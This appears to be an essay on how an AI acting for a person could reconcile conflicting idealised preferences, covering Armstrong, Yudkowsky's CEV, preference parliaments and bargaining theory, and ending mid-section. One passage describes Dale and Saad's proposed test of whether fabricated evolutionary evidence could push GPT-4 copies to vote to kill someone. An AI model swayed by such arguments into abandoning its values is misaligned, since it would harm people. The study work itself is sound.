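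Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, makes a similar argument in *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute interview about his plan for learning what people value. He describes a diner who swaps her chocolate mousse for cherry pie, and the cherry pie for maple pie, then notices the cycle, finds it ridiculous and refuses to continue. She has become consistent, but only by stopping wherever she happened to be. Armstrong would rather the AI resolved the inconsistency deliberately. He also expects that people who gain more control over their own minds will push themselves towards utility functions anyway, as he thinks some investment bankers have already done with money.

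Gaps in Ana's preferences can also leave her worse off. Suppose A+ is the research post with a higher salary. Ana prefers A+ to A but can't rank either against the orchestra. She might swap A+ for the orchestra one month and the orchestra for A the next, ending up in the same job on less pay. She could avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option she had already given up, but an AI acting for her would need to know that she wanted to follow this rule.

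An AI that makes many choices for someone therefore needs a policy for handling conflicts among her preferences, and the obvious source is her own standards. The diner shows one such standard when she is amused by her cyclic preferences. Another is the common view that a plan to lose weight should count for more than a craving for cake, which is Armstrong's example of a meta-preference.

A person can have a utility function without having simple values. Armstrong points out that someone who cares only about following rules has a utility function that assigns 1 to obeying all of them and 0 to breaking any. A utility function could even include a wish to let the order of one's experiences shape one's preferences. But this flexibility also means that consistency gives very little guidance, since a function that favours Ana going to the laboratory is as consistent as one that favours her going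 home to her parents.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. This better-informed Fred is so close to the real one that we hardly notice we have imagined him. If Fred is instead a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, it is much harder to say what he would want in the code of an advanced AI. He would need years of education to answer, and Yudkowsky accepts that different possible futures of Fred would probably produce different AIs.

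CEV applies this idea to everyone. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together, and it acts where the results converge. The same extrapolation for Ana alone would be her personal CEV. Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far the AI can rely on an extrapolated wish, though he calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

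Spread is unpredictability. Someone who will certainly want a banana tomorrow has no spread, while someone with a 30 per cent chance of wanting one has some. The uncertainty might come from quantum randomness, missing facts, or a calculation too large to carry out. When humanity's future has a lot of spread because people have not yet made up their minds, the AI should leave options open and wait for them to decide.

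Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, a person is muddled about bananas if she would not want one when given it, but would complain indignantly if she didn't get one. Muddled wishes carry less weight, and Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

Distance depends on how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now, and on how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before the wish became obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

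Yudkowsky wants all three measures to weaken instructions to do something faster than they weaken warnings against doing it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If spread and muddle grow too high, the AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

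Ana's selves would produce a lot of spread, since each has a different favourite. None is muddled, and Ana could presumably understand all three, so the distance is short. Under these rules, the AI should keep her options open, perhaps by asking the university for more time, and leave the choice to her.

The measures do not cover every failure to cohere. Suppose someone would predictably say, after any amount of reflection, that she cannot rank the pyramids against the giant panda. Her answer has no spread because it is predictable, no muddle because it contains no contradiction, and little distance because she would say the same today. The AI could extrapolate her values perfectly and still have no ranking of the two.

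Yudkowsky revised part of the scheme before he finished the essay. He came to think that the rules about coherence and influence were features of a nice world to live in, but did not need to be part of the AI's starting procedure. He feared that requiring a compromise for every change would make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first design with a better one.

### The step without instructions

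As Yudkowsky described it in 2004, CEV acts on wishes that already cohere and is very cautious about the rest. His later comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article is more ambitious, because he assumes that a rational agent needs a coherent utility function. Besides correcting the beliefs in its model of a person, as in the bleach example, the AI could let the model think longer and give it more self-knowledge. Yudkowsky calls this "construing" a volition. He avoids "extrapolating" because Muehlhauser and Williamson used that word for something narrower, which he likens to operating on a person and predicting what happens next.

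He wants a procedure that a programmer could write down. He compares philosophers' theories to the advice that a chess program should make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed ones. The programmer needs a test for whether a position is a win. With that test and unlimited computing power, the program could search every line of play and never make a mistake, and with less power it could approximate this.

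Correcting a false belief is a definite instruction of this kind, but Yudkowsky admits he has no equally definite instruction for extracting a coherent utility function. He doubts that infinite knowledge would be enough, or that changing a single part of the model and running it forward would work. A programmer following his account would know how to correct Ana's beliefs about orchestras, but would have no test for whether the AI had combined her conflicting aims correctly.

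### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong tries to write the missing instructions. He thinks people's preferences are contradictory, changeable, open to manipulation and underdefined, so he expects the AI to have to construct a consistent set of values rather than discover an existing one. He asks only that the result be adequate.

The AI begins by collecting what Armstrong calls partial preferences, which are judgments a person makes within a small mental model of a situation. For example, she might think that going to the cinema would be better with a certain friend than without him. Almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting this judgment. Armstrong looks for preferences in mental models because people sometimes lie, and because behaviour alone can't reveal both what someone wants and how rational she is. He argues in his *Ultra-simplified research agenda* that the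 AI would need a human theory of mind to find these preferences. People use theirs without effort but cannot easily spell it out, so it is hard to give to a machine. The AI could at least check its interpretations against the world. If it interprets a brain pattern as hunger, but the pattern appears only when the person is having sex, the interpretation is wrong.

Next, the AI generalises from the judgment about the cinema and others like it. It works out how much she likes films and company in general, then extends this to cases she has never considered, such as a friend who is present only in virtual reality. Armstrong regards this as the hardest of the four problems. He imagines a race of people bred to want very strongly to be slaves, though they do not enjoy it. We usually object to slavery on the assumption that it is involuntary, and we have no settled view of voluntary slavery. He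 would rather the AI avoided futures in which so many of our moral categories no longer apply.

The AI then puts the preferences on a common scale, weights them by how strongly the person holds them, adjusts the weights to fit her meta-preferences, and combines the weighted preferences into one utility function. Armstrong specifies a default for each stage so that the process always reaches an answer. The person's strong meta-preferences can override these defaults.

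We can try the last stages on Ana. (Armstrong would start from her present preferences, so applying his method to her three idealised selves is an adaptation.) With equal weights the totals are 19, 16 and 12, as before, and Ana becomes a researcher. But the AI first has to make the selves' scales comparable. Armstrong admits that he has not found a way of scaling preferences with all the properties he would like, but the one he uses sets the best possible outcome at 1 and the average outcome at 0. Treating Ana's three options as the only outcomes gives these scores:

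| | Research post (A) | Orchestra (B) | Near her parents (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | −1.14 |
| Self 2 | −0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Self 3 | 0.73 | −1.73 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1.06 | −0.58 | −0.48 |

The research post still ranks first, but staying near her parents now ranks above the orchestra. If the university withdrew its offer, the AI's choice of scale would determine which of the other two lives Ana got. If the AI then recalculated the averages without the post, the orchestra would again rank above staying near her parents.

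Armstrong adds the scores for preferences about the world, but he thinks people's preferences about their own identity are more fragile, so he combines those by something closer to taking the lowest score. If the AI strictly took the lowest of Ana's original scores for each option, all three options would get 0, since each is the worst option for one of her selves. The result therefore depends on whether wanting to be a musician is a preference about the world or about her identity.

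Armstrong estimated about a 10 per cent chance that the whole plan would work and a 95 per cent chance that some of its ideas would be very useful elsewhere.

### What gives a meta-preference its authority

Now suppose that Ana wishes she were less ambitious, and that Self 1, who loves the research post and gives staying near her parents a 0, is the ambitious one. The AI might then give Self 1 less weight. With the original scores, the totals change as follows.

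| Weight on Self 1 | Research post (A) | Orchestra (B) | Near her parents (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 11.8 | 12 |
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 12 |

If a dislike of ambition lowers Self 1's weight by more than 0.7, Ana goes home to her parents, even though none of her selves has changed her mind about anything. A milder dislike doesn't change her decision.

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* contains a similar case. A robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins, and also has some untidy preferences about objects on a conveyor belt. One of its meta-preferences is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. This meta-preference lowers the weights of the robot's other preferences, and since no weight can go below zero, the ones about the conveyor belt end up with zero weight. Armstrong says this may seem surprising, since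 the rewards on the belt could be much larger than the weight of the meta-preference.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online explanation of Yudkowsky's proposal, counts better self-control among the improvements, and concedes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Carlsmith's point that a desire about a desire has no automatic authority applies to this question.

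Yudkowsky's 2004 essay contains a partial answer. In its example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and is rationalising. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that Fred's wish to be free of hatred will grow over the years, even after he learns that celestial beings do not exist, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would therefore not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

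Fred's meta-preference has some authority here because it survives the loss of a false belief and opposes a desire that depends partly on self-deception. Ana's wish to be less ambitious has neither advantage. Self 1 is not deceiving herself about research, and she is who Ana would become through one perfectly good route of reflection. If Self 1 no longer wishes to be less ambitious, an AI that disregarded her because the present Ana has that wish would be letting the present Ana overrule one of the idealised selves it set out to consult. The AI would have a better case for giving Self 1 less weight if all three selves, including Self 1, still wished that Ana were less ambitious.

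Armstrong accepts that any procedure will contain arbitrary choices, and proposes a test for whether they are tolerable. Someone might be torn between maximising the total amount of welfare in the world and maximising the average. A powerful AI might produce very different futures depending on whether it split the weight 50–50 or 45–55. Armstrong thinks a method has failed if such a small change can turn an acceptable future into a disaster. Ana's case seems to pass. When Self 1's weight is near 0.3, a tiny change moves Ana from the laboratory to her parents' town, and most people would call both decent lives. However, Self 2 thinks the laboratory is the worst life on offer and Self 1 thinks the same of her parents' town, so the two selves might disagree about how much the change matters.

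### Whether coherence leads to ethics

Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that an AI could work out good values just by trying to be coherent. If so, its designers would not need to worry so much about the weights. He is responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes a superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible and converts everything, including people, into paperclips.

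Petersen points out that "maximise paperclips" is not yet a definite goal. It doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a world with no paper left to hold together. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and if the AI judges its final goal by some further standard, that standard seems to be the real final goal. Petersen proposes overall coherence as the standard. The AI would look for a version of its goal that fitted its beliefs and its other aims, treating none of them as fixed. He thinks coherence has enough content to guide the search but is too formal to be a goal itself.

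A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its future selves. Petersen illustrates this with Hortense, a character from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, but once Tuesday comes she minds it as much as anyone. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, and then has to hire thugs to drag her there because she knows she will try to cancel. An AI that avoided this sort of conflict would treat the aims of its future selves as continuous with its own. Since software can split and copy itself, the AI would see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.

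Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the past. The designers built the AI to pursue their goals, and other people had influenced the designers, so the AI would try to make sense of its own goal in light of everyone's. He suggests that forming one's own goals by looking for coherence among all creatures' goals "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

The step from descendants to predecessors is the least convincing. A woman might learn that her parents had her so that somebody would take over the family shop. This would help explain why she exists, but she could decline to run the shop without being in conflict with herself as Hortense is. Petersen does not claim that coherence is enough by itself. He mentions Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering, so he needs the further claims about copies and predecessors. He also admits that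 the argument would not apply to an AI whose goal was simple enough to specify exactly, perhaps by defining a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size.

He gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, noting that his claims are less plausible together than separately. Six independent claims would each have to be about 82 per cent likely to produce that figure. Even if all his claims were true, they would not determine what the AI should do about Ana, because someone who goes into research and someone who goes home to her parents can both have coherent goals and treat everyone else well.

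### Small steps to an abhorrent end

Armstrong's story "Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death" also describes how idealisation could go wrong. A version of Armstrong wants to be more compassionate, and with each round of idealisation he extends his compassion to more things. He comes to value insects as much as humans, and then rocks too. Finally he wants to remove humans because of the damage they can do to mountains. The original Armstrong would be appalled, even though each version became the kind of person the previous version wished to be.

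The problem with any procedure that stops only when a person approves of their own values is that, as Armstrong says, those values could be arbitrarily far from where the person started. Suppose each improved version of Ana keeps 90 per cent of what the previous version valued. Each change is small, but after ten she has only about 35 per cent of her original values.

Armstrong's remedy is to keep the final values close to the original ones. The AI should correct preferences that rest on factual mistakes but otherwise respect the person's original values as far as it can. A rule that Ana must keep at least half of her original values would halt the process in the example after six steps. But some people's values ought to change a great deal. Yudkowsky recalls how recently black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and wants CEV to look far enough ahead to find the present practices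 that will horrify us later. A rule that kept everyone close to their original values would have preserved segregationists' belief in segregation. Armstrong concedes that his method would give an evil person an evil utility function, and that he does not know how to allow for continued moral improvement without also allowing values to drift.

Yudkowsky's measure of distance helps somewhat. If the steps that led to Mahatma Armstrong were shaky, or his reasons hard to explain, the AI would give little weight to his instruction to remove humanity. But it would give more weight to his warnings, and a man who values rocks as much as people might object to every road and quarry. In CEV proper, the wishes of billions of other people would outweigh his. Personal CEV lacks this protection, so an AI advising Ana would have to take each of her stranger selves more seriously than an AI acting for everyone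 would.

Everyday advice can follow a more cautious rule. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and should defer to a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, but an AI that helps Ana with her career is more like the human helper.

Petersen's reasoner also widens its concern in stages, from its future selves to its copies, its designers and then everyone, because it can find no sharp line at which to stop. Mahatma Armstrong took a similar path. Petersen can reply that rocks have no goals, so a reasoner looking for coherence among goals would never reach them. But it would reach insects if they have goals, and insects vastly outnumber us.

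### Values lost in the process

A procedure that makes someone's preferences consistent can also delete things she values. Armstrong's *Toy model piece #1*, which he has since replaced with a later version, removes cycles by giving every option in a cycle the same number. It would make May's student, whose preferences were cyclical, indifferent between all three candidates, discarding everything he had said about whom he wanted to marry. Bernheim and Rangel's rule also removed the cycle, but it kept his preference for A over B.

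The same model can change a ranking because of distinctions that nobody cares about. It spaces the options in each chain of preferences evenly around zero. If someone ranks four worlds, with D the best, and separately ranks three others, with Z the best, D scores 3 and Z scores 2. One reader suggested adding two near-copies of the worst world to the shorter chain, each differing by the position of a single atom and very slightly worse than the last. This raises Z's score to 4, above D's. Armstrong replied that such tiny differences belong in a separate preference with a very low weight. That would fix the example, but someone has to decide which differences are tiny before using the method.

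Armstrong worries more about this kind of loss than most advocates of consistency do. He is wary of reflective equilibrium because the easiest way to reach it is to have very simple preferences, or none. If many different people ended up with similar values after reflecting, he would suspect that the process had removed most of what made them different, rather than take the convergence as a sign of success. His method keeps conflicting preferences and weighs them against each other, which he thinks is usually possible because few human preferences are exactly opposed.

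This is a good reply when new options can appear. An AI that has kept all of Ana's values will notice a research post in her parents' town with an amateur orchestra nearby, whereas an AI that had reduced her values to those of a scientist would see no reason to prefer it to a post abroad. The reply is less comforting when she has only the three original options, since she will still have to give up two of the ways of living that matter to her. And if she thinks her parents and her career cannot be traded against each other at all, an AI that assigns them weights has already overruled her.

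The method also leaves out the wish not to be given one's values by a machine. Armstrong expects most people would reject any account of their preferences that an AI assembled for them, however good. He considers this meta-preference perfectly reasonable but has not found a way to include it.

An AI can sometimes help a person without making her preferences consistent. Arbital's example is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could give her whichever topping she would pick from all three at once, or the one she would enjoy most, though if she is a vegetarian it should not give her pepperoni just because she would like the taste. It could also let her choose and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. Any of these three approaches would be sensible for dinner, and she can have a different topping tomorrow. Ana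 may not be able to change her mind so easily. If she spends ten years in a laboratory, she will probably be too late for the orchestra, and her parents may no longer be alive.

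## Letting several idealised selves vote or bargain

An AI could also handle the conflict among Ana's idealised selves by leaving their values as they are and finding a fair way for them to decide. Citizens can hold an election without first agreeing about taxes, and losing the election does not show that a side reasoned badly. If Ana's three selves are equally well informed and reason equally well, an AI has no good ground for calling two of them mistaken, but it might still be able to treat all three fairly.

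### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest that an AI could find a person's CEV by simulating many versions of that person. Ana's versions would start from different times in her life and follow different paths of development. The AI would then give some of them seats in a parliament, where they would vote on the choices Ana faces and trade with one another. A self who cares a lot about which city Ana lives in, and little about her job, could give way on the job in return for support on the city.

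The idea of letting several idealised selves vote or bargain is adapted from Nick Bostrom, who proposed a parliament of moral theories for people who are unsure which theory is true. Bostrom (2009) called his parliament "a kind of metaphor" and did not think it was exactly correct.

Muehlhauser and Williamson claim that the parliament escapes three of Sobel's four objections. It answers his objection about too many voices by giving them a way to reach a decision. It also avoids both of his objections to the amnesia model, because each member lives only one life and never has to absorb the others' memories or stay sane while doing so. They admit that it may not escape the fourth objection, since a vote won't correct a bias that most of the voters share. That objection is that an idealised self might find Ana's life so limited that she would rather Ana were dead.

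Yudkowsky, commenting on their article, thinks this bias comes from judging a life by how far it falls below one's own. People typically feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains, so a superhuman Ana would see the actual Ana's life as a terrible loss. Such judgments already lead people to make cyclic choices, and he would have the AI replace them with judgments about outcomes when it makes a person's values consistent. The improved Ana would also understand accurately how the actual Ana experiences her life, and would recognise her good days as good. But this relies on the step for which Yudkowsky had no definite instructions.

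The members of the parliament could also misjudge lives they have not lived. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept this because they want a method for discovering what Ana values, not a definition of it, and such a method can be useful even if it makes some mistakes. They say they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted. That seems right, but a survey of Ana's selves would be informative too. Unlike a survey, a parliament also has to produce a decision, and that decision depends on its rules.

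### Bargaining before the vote

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest rules for Bostrom's original version of the approach. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 per cent credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30 per cent to one on which the welfare of all vertebrates matters, 10 per cent to one that includes all animals, and 20 per cent to one that forbids pork. The pie is the best choice under her most probable theory, and the linguine has the best chance of being permissible. However, most delegates strongly object to the pie and some strongly object to the clams, while none strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the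 curry, though few would have put it first.

The delegates bargain believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. A party with 60 per cent of the seats therefore can't ignore the others, since it expects to lose four times in ten. But once everyone has voted, the option with the most votes simply wins, which prevents a fringe option from being chosen by bad luck.

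Suppose each of Ana's selves has one seat and expects an option's chance of being chosen to equal its share of the votes. Self 1 scores the research post, the orchestra and staying near her parents at 10, 6 and 0, Self 2 at 0, 10 and 2, and Self 3 at 9, 0 and 10. If each votes for her favourite, their expected scores are 5.33, 4 and 6.33 respectively. No two selves can both raise their expected scores by agreeing to vote for the same option. Selves 1 and 3 come closest, but if Self 3 switched her vote to the research post, her expected score would fall to 6. Each option therefore gets one vote, and the parliament reaches no decision.

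Now suppose the AI finds a part-time research post in her parents' town, with an amateur orchestra nearby, and the selves score it 6, 5 and 7. All three prefer this to the lottery, so they have reason to vote for it together. An AI that added up the scores would still choose the original research post, by 19 to 18. Newberry and Ord consider this an important advantage of bargaining, since adding scores tends to favour options that are excellent by one standard and dreadful by another.

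However, the deal has to be binding. If Self 3 promised to support the part-time post and then voted to stay near her parents, she would expect 8 instead of 7. The selves also have to believe that the lottery will decide the outcome. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their delegates don't know how the votes will really be counted, because the delegates are imaginary. But Ana's idealised selves are supposed to be exceptionally well informed, so an AI would be unlikely to fool them.

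### Arrow's theorem within one person

Newberry and Ord admit that their parliament can make intransitive judgments from one decision to the next, and call this a major theoretical defect. They illustrate it with the same majority cycle that Ana's selves produce. A 1951 theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that replacing majority voting with a cleverer rule would not remove every defect of this kind.

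Arrow considered rules that combine several individuals' rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. Here the individuals are Ana's selves, and the conditions are as follows.

- The rule works for any rankings the selves might have.
- The overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- If every self prefers X to Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the selves order X and Y, and not on where they put other options. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
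- No self is a dictator, whose every preference automatically becomes the overall preference.

He proved that no rule can satisfy all five, so any rule for Ana's selves must give up at least one. It might not need to handle every possible combination of rankings, because her selves all developed from the same woman and their rankings may vary less than those of strangers. But it would still have to handle the combination they already have, which makes majority voting fail. Ana could also accept a dictator more easily than a country could if one of her selves were clearly the wisest, but by assumption none of them is.

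Majority voting on pairs can violate transitivity. A rule that awards three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third can violate independence, because moving a third option up or down a ranking can change the gap between the other two. This rule also leaves Ana with a tie, at six points per option. Each option comes first once, second once and last once, so any rule that uses only the rankings and treats the selves alike and the options alike must produce the same tie. Breaking the tie in a parliament without favouring a self or an option requires information about how strong each member's preferences are.

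### Adding scores

Adding Ana's original scores gives totals of 19, 16 and 12. The resulting ranking is complete and transitive, with the research post first, and no self is a dictator. Arrow's theorem does not apply because this method uses information that rankings lack about how a point on one self's scale compares with a point on another's.

Suppose we double Self 2's scores to 0, 20 and 4. Her preferences, including those over gambles, stay the same, since only the unit has changed. But the totals are now 19, 26 and 14, so Ana joins the orchestra. Multiplying Self 2's scores by anything more than 1.3 changes the winner.

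Muehlhauser and Williamson recognise this as a version, within one person, of the old problem of comparing different people's well-being. Scoring every self from 0 to 10, as the original scores did, is fair only if each self has the same amount at stake. But Self 1 might be fairly happy in any of the three lives, while Self 2 might find life without music unbearable. Equal ranges would then understate what Self 2 stands to lose.

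Strength of preference may be easier to compare within one person than between strangers. Ana can remember how badly she wanted a bicycle at ten, and can say whether she wants the research post more. But her idealised selves do not share memories of what shaped them, and intensity of feeling is only one possible measure of how much something matters to her. Nobody has identified a fact that determines how to convert one self's scores into another's, so an AI that adds the scores has to choose a conversion rate.

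### Bargaining without common units

John Nash devised a solution to bargaining problems that needs no exchange rate between the parties' scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to moral theories, and it works the same way for selves. Each self has a baseline, the score she gets if the bargaining fails. The solution is the option or lottery that maximises the product of the selves' gains over their baselines.

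Let each self's baseline be her worst outcome, which is 0 for all three. None of Ana's options will do by itself, because each is some self's worst and so makes the product zero. The selves have to use a lottery. Suppose it gives her the research post with probability p and the orchestra with probability 1 − p. The expected gains are:

- Self 1: 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p
- Self 2: 10(1 − p)
- Self 3: 9p

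The product is 90p(1 − p)(6 + 4p). Setting its derivative to zero gives 6p² + 2p − 3 = 0, so p is about 0.56. Ana has a 56 per cent chance of the research post and a 44 per cent chance of the orchestra. She has no chance of staying near her parents, because moving one percentage point of probability to that option from either of the others would lower the product by about half a per cent.

If we double Self 2's scores, her gain becomes 20(1 − p). This doubles the product for every lottery, so the best lottery stays the same. If the part-time post were available, the selves would choose it over any lottery, since its product is 6 × 5 × 7 = 210 and the best lottery's is about 183.

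Nash's solution also violates the spirit of Arrow's independence condition. Suppose Ana can no longer stay near her parents. She had no chance of doing so anyway, but the orchestra is now Self 1's worst outcome, and her baseline rises from 0 to 6. The product becomes 4p × 10(1 − p) × 9p, and the chance of the research post rises from 56 to 67 per cent. (Bargaining theorists use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a different condition, which Nash's solution satisfies as long as the baselines stay fixed.)

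The result also depends on the choice of baseline. When two companies negotiate, there is usually a fact about what will happen if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact of this kind. They mention several possible baselines, which give very different results for Ana's original three options.

| Baseline | Research post | Orchestra | Near her parents |
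|---|---|---|---|
| Each self's worst outcome | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| A random draw among the selves' favourites | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Doing nothing, so that Ana stays near her parents | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the baseline is the random draw, any other lottery would be worse for at least one self, so the selves would keep the draw. If the baseline is doing nothing, Self 3 already has her favourite and will not agree to any change. Nash's solution removes the arbitrary choice of units, but an AI would still have to choose a baseline, and that choice matters at least as much.

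### Whether a lottery is acceptable

The 56–44 lottery gives Self 2 an expected score of 4.4, but it is fair to Self 2 only before the draw. Afterwards, Ana will become either a musician, which Self 2 scores at 10, or a researcher, which Self 2 scores at 0.

People accept lotteries when several of them have equally good claims to something they cannot divide. Drawing lots gives each claimant a chance without pretending that one of them deserves it more. Choosing one of Ana's three options outright would also give one of her selves her worst outcome, with no chance of anything better. But claimants in an ordinary lottery go on to lead separate lives, whereas only one Ana has to live with this result. If someone asked her why she had given up music, she might want a better reason than that her AI had chosen at random.

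Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a similar doubt. They imagine James, who is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more and wants to split his charitable budget between them. Nash's solution can justify the split, but in their example it ranks the split equally with tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one cause. They doubt that people who like splitting would be as happy to toss the coin.

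They also show that the result of a bargain can depend on how many decisions it covers. In their example, Jenny has equal credence in two moral theories. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. The decision about money matters more under the first theory, and the decision about killing matters more under the second. Her combined choices score as follows under each theory.

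| | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, Nash's solution is to toss a fair coin both times, which has an expected score of 0 on each theory. If she takes the decisions together, she can let the two die and fund the extinction work, which scores 9 on both theories. An AI advising Ana should therefore let her selves trade across as many choices as possible. But Newberry and Ord concede that a single bargain covering her whole life would be far too complicated to work out, and they rely on common sense to decide when to convene the parliament.

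Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining between moral theories is worse than at least one version of adding up the theories' scores. Their reasons also apply to idealised selves, though adding looks less attractive when nobody knows how to compare one self's scores with another's.

### Who gets a seat

Changing the units of Self 2's scores doesn't affect Nash's solution, but giving her more seats does. Suppose the AI simulates another Ana who took almost the same route as Self 2 and has the same scores. Adding her as a fourth member lowers the chance of the research post from 56 to 37.5 per cent. An AI that happened to simulate many musical childhoods could therefore put Ana in the orchestra even if every simulation were accurate.

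Newberry and Ord avoid this problem by allocating seats according to each theory's probability. If someone splits utilitarianism into ten varieties, the varieties share the seats that utilitarianism already had. An AI could do the same for Ana by allocating seats according to the probability that each self is right about how Ana should live. But this requires a fact about how Ana should live, and idealising subjectivists deny that there is one apart from what the selves want. Weighting seats by Ana's meta-preferences instead would bring back the question of what gives those preferences their authority.

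Muehlhauser and Williamson also worry that if most of the lives open to someone would drive her insane, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". An AI could exclude the mad, but it would then need a standard of sanity. In his comments, Yudkowsky raises the similar case of a version of himself addicted to heroin, who would think heroin was a wonderful idea. He does not want that to count as a reason to give him any. Most people would agree with him, but it is harder to say whether the altruist whom a novel turned into an egoist should keep her vote. Whoever writes the entry rules decides such cases, which settles part of the disagreement before anyone votes.

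One commenter asked why a parliament should be acceptable within a person when nobody regards it as a final solution to the same problem between people. Newberry and Ord accept much of this criticism of their own model. They say specifying the model fully might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

### Whether simulated selves could be wronged

If the AI simulates Ana's possible selves accurately enough, it may create people. Muehlhauser and Williamson mention this concern only briefly, but it could be a serious objection. Self 2 would have spent years becoming a musician in order to vote on another person's career, and the AI might then switch her off. A commenter quotes Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, in which most advanced civilisations either avoid simulating people in such detail or commit themselves to running the simulations indefinitely. An AI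 that convened a parliament whenever Ana had a difficult decision would soon need a lot of computing power to follow the second policy.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to use an abstract model that predicts what Ana would conclude without recreating her in full. He admits he doesn't know how to model conscious experiences accurately without producing any, and compares this to modelling how things get wet without modelling water.

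This is especially awkward for anyone who adopts the parliament in response to Sobel. If Ana has to live certain lives to judge them, as Sobel believed, an abstract model may leave out the experiences that qualify a member to vote. But if an abstract model is good enough, it is less clear why the AI needs members who have each lived a different life, since one well-informed advisor might be able to judge all those lives. A parliament might still be useful, because different routes of reflection could produce different values, but it would no longer need simulations detailed enough to be people.

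### A parliament that seldom acts

A parliament can also be made up of AI systems with different outlooks instead of simulated selves, as Dale and Saad (2024) propose in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. They worry that a clever argument might lead a powerful AI to abandon good values. For example, the AI might learn that natural selection shaped human morality for reasons unrelated to moral truth, and conclude that human morality is unjustified. They would therefore give power to the parliament instead of any single AI, and let it act only when its members largely agree. They conjecture that different outlooks will be vulnerable to different bad arguments, so a bad argument will usually produce deadlock.

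Dale and Saad suggest a simple test using three copies of the language model GPT-4, trained to respond as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common-sense morality. Experimenters would give them invented evidence that evolution produced the belief that premature death is bad, independently of any moral facts. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. If killing required a unanimous vote, one vote against would prevent it. Dale and Saad present this as an illustration and report no results.

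The design assumes that doing nothing is usually safer than doing the wrong thing, because people can correct inaction later. Dale and Saad acknowledge that this assumption fails in combat and motorway driving, and that a large parliament requiring unanimity might hardly ever act. The university's Friday deadline is a more everyday exception, since Ana's three selves would not agree on any of the original options by then.

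## Acting only where the idealised preferences agree

When Ana's parliament reaches a deadlock, an AI could treat the deadlock as a fact about Ana. Perhaps she has no preference between research and music for an AI to find. In that case the AI should leave that question unsettled and act only on the preferences that all her selves share.

### The unanimity rule

The unanimity rule ranks one option above another only if every idealised self prefers it. Suppose the university also offers Ana the same research post on a worse contract (D), and her selves score the four options like this.

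| | Research post (A) | Orchestra (B) | Near her parents (C) | Worse contract (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Self 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −1 |
| Self 3 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

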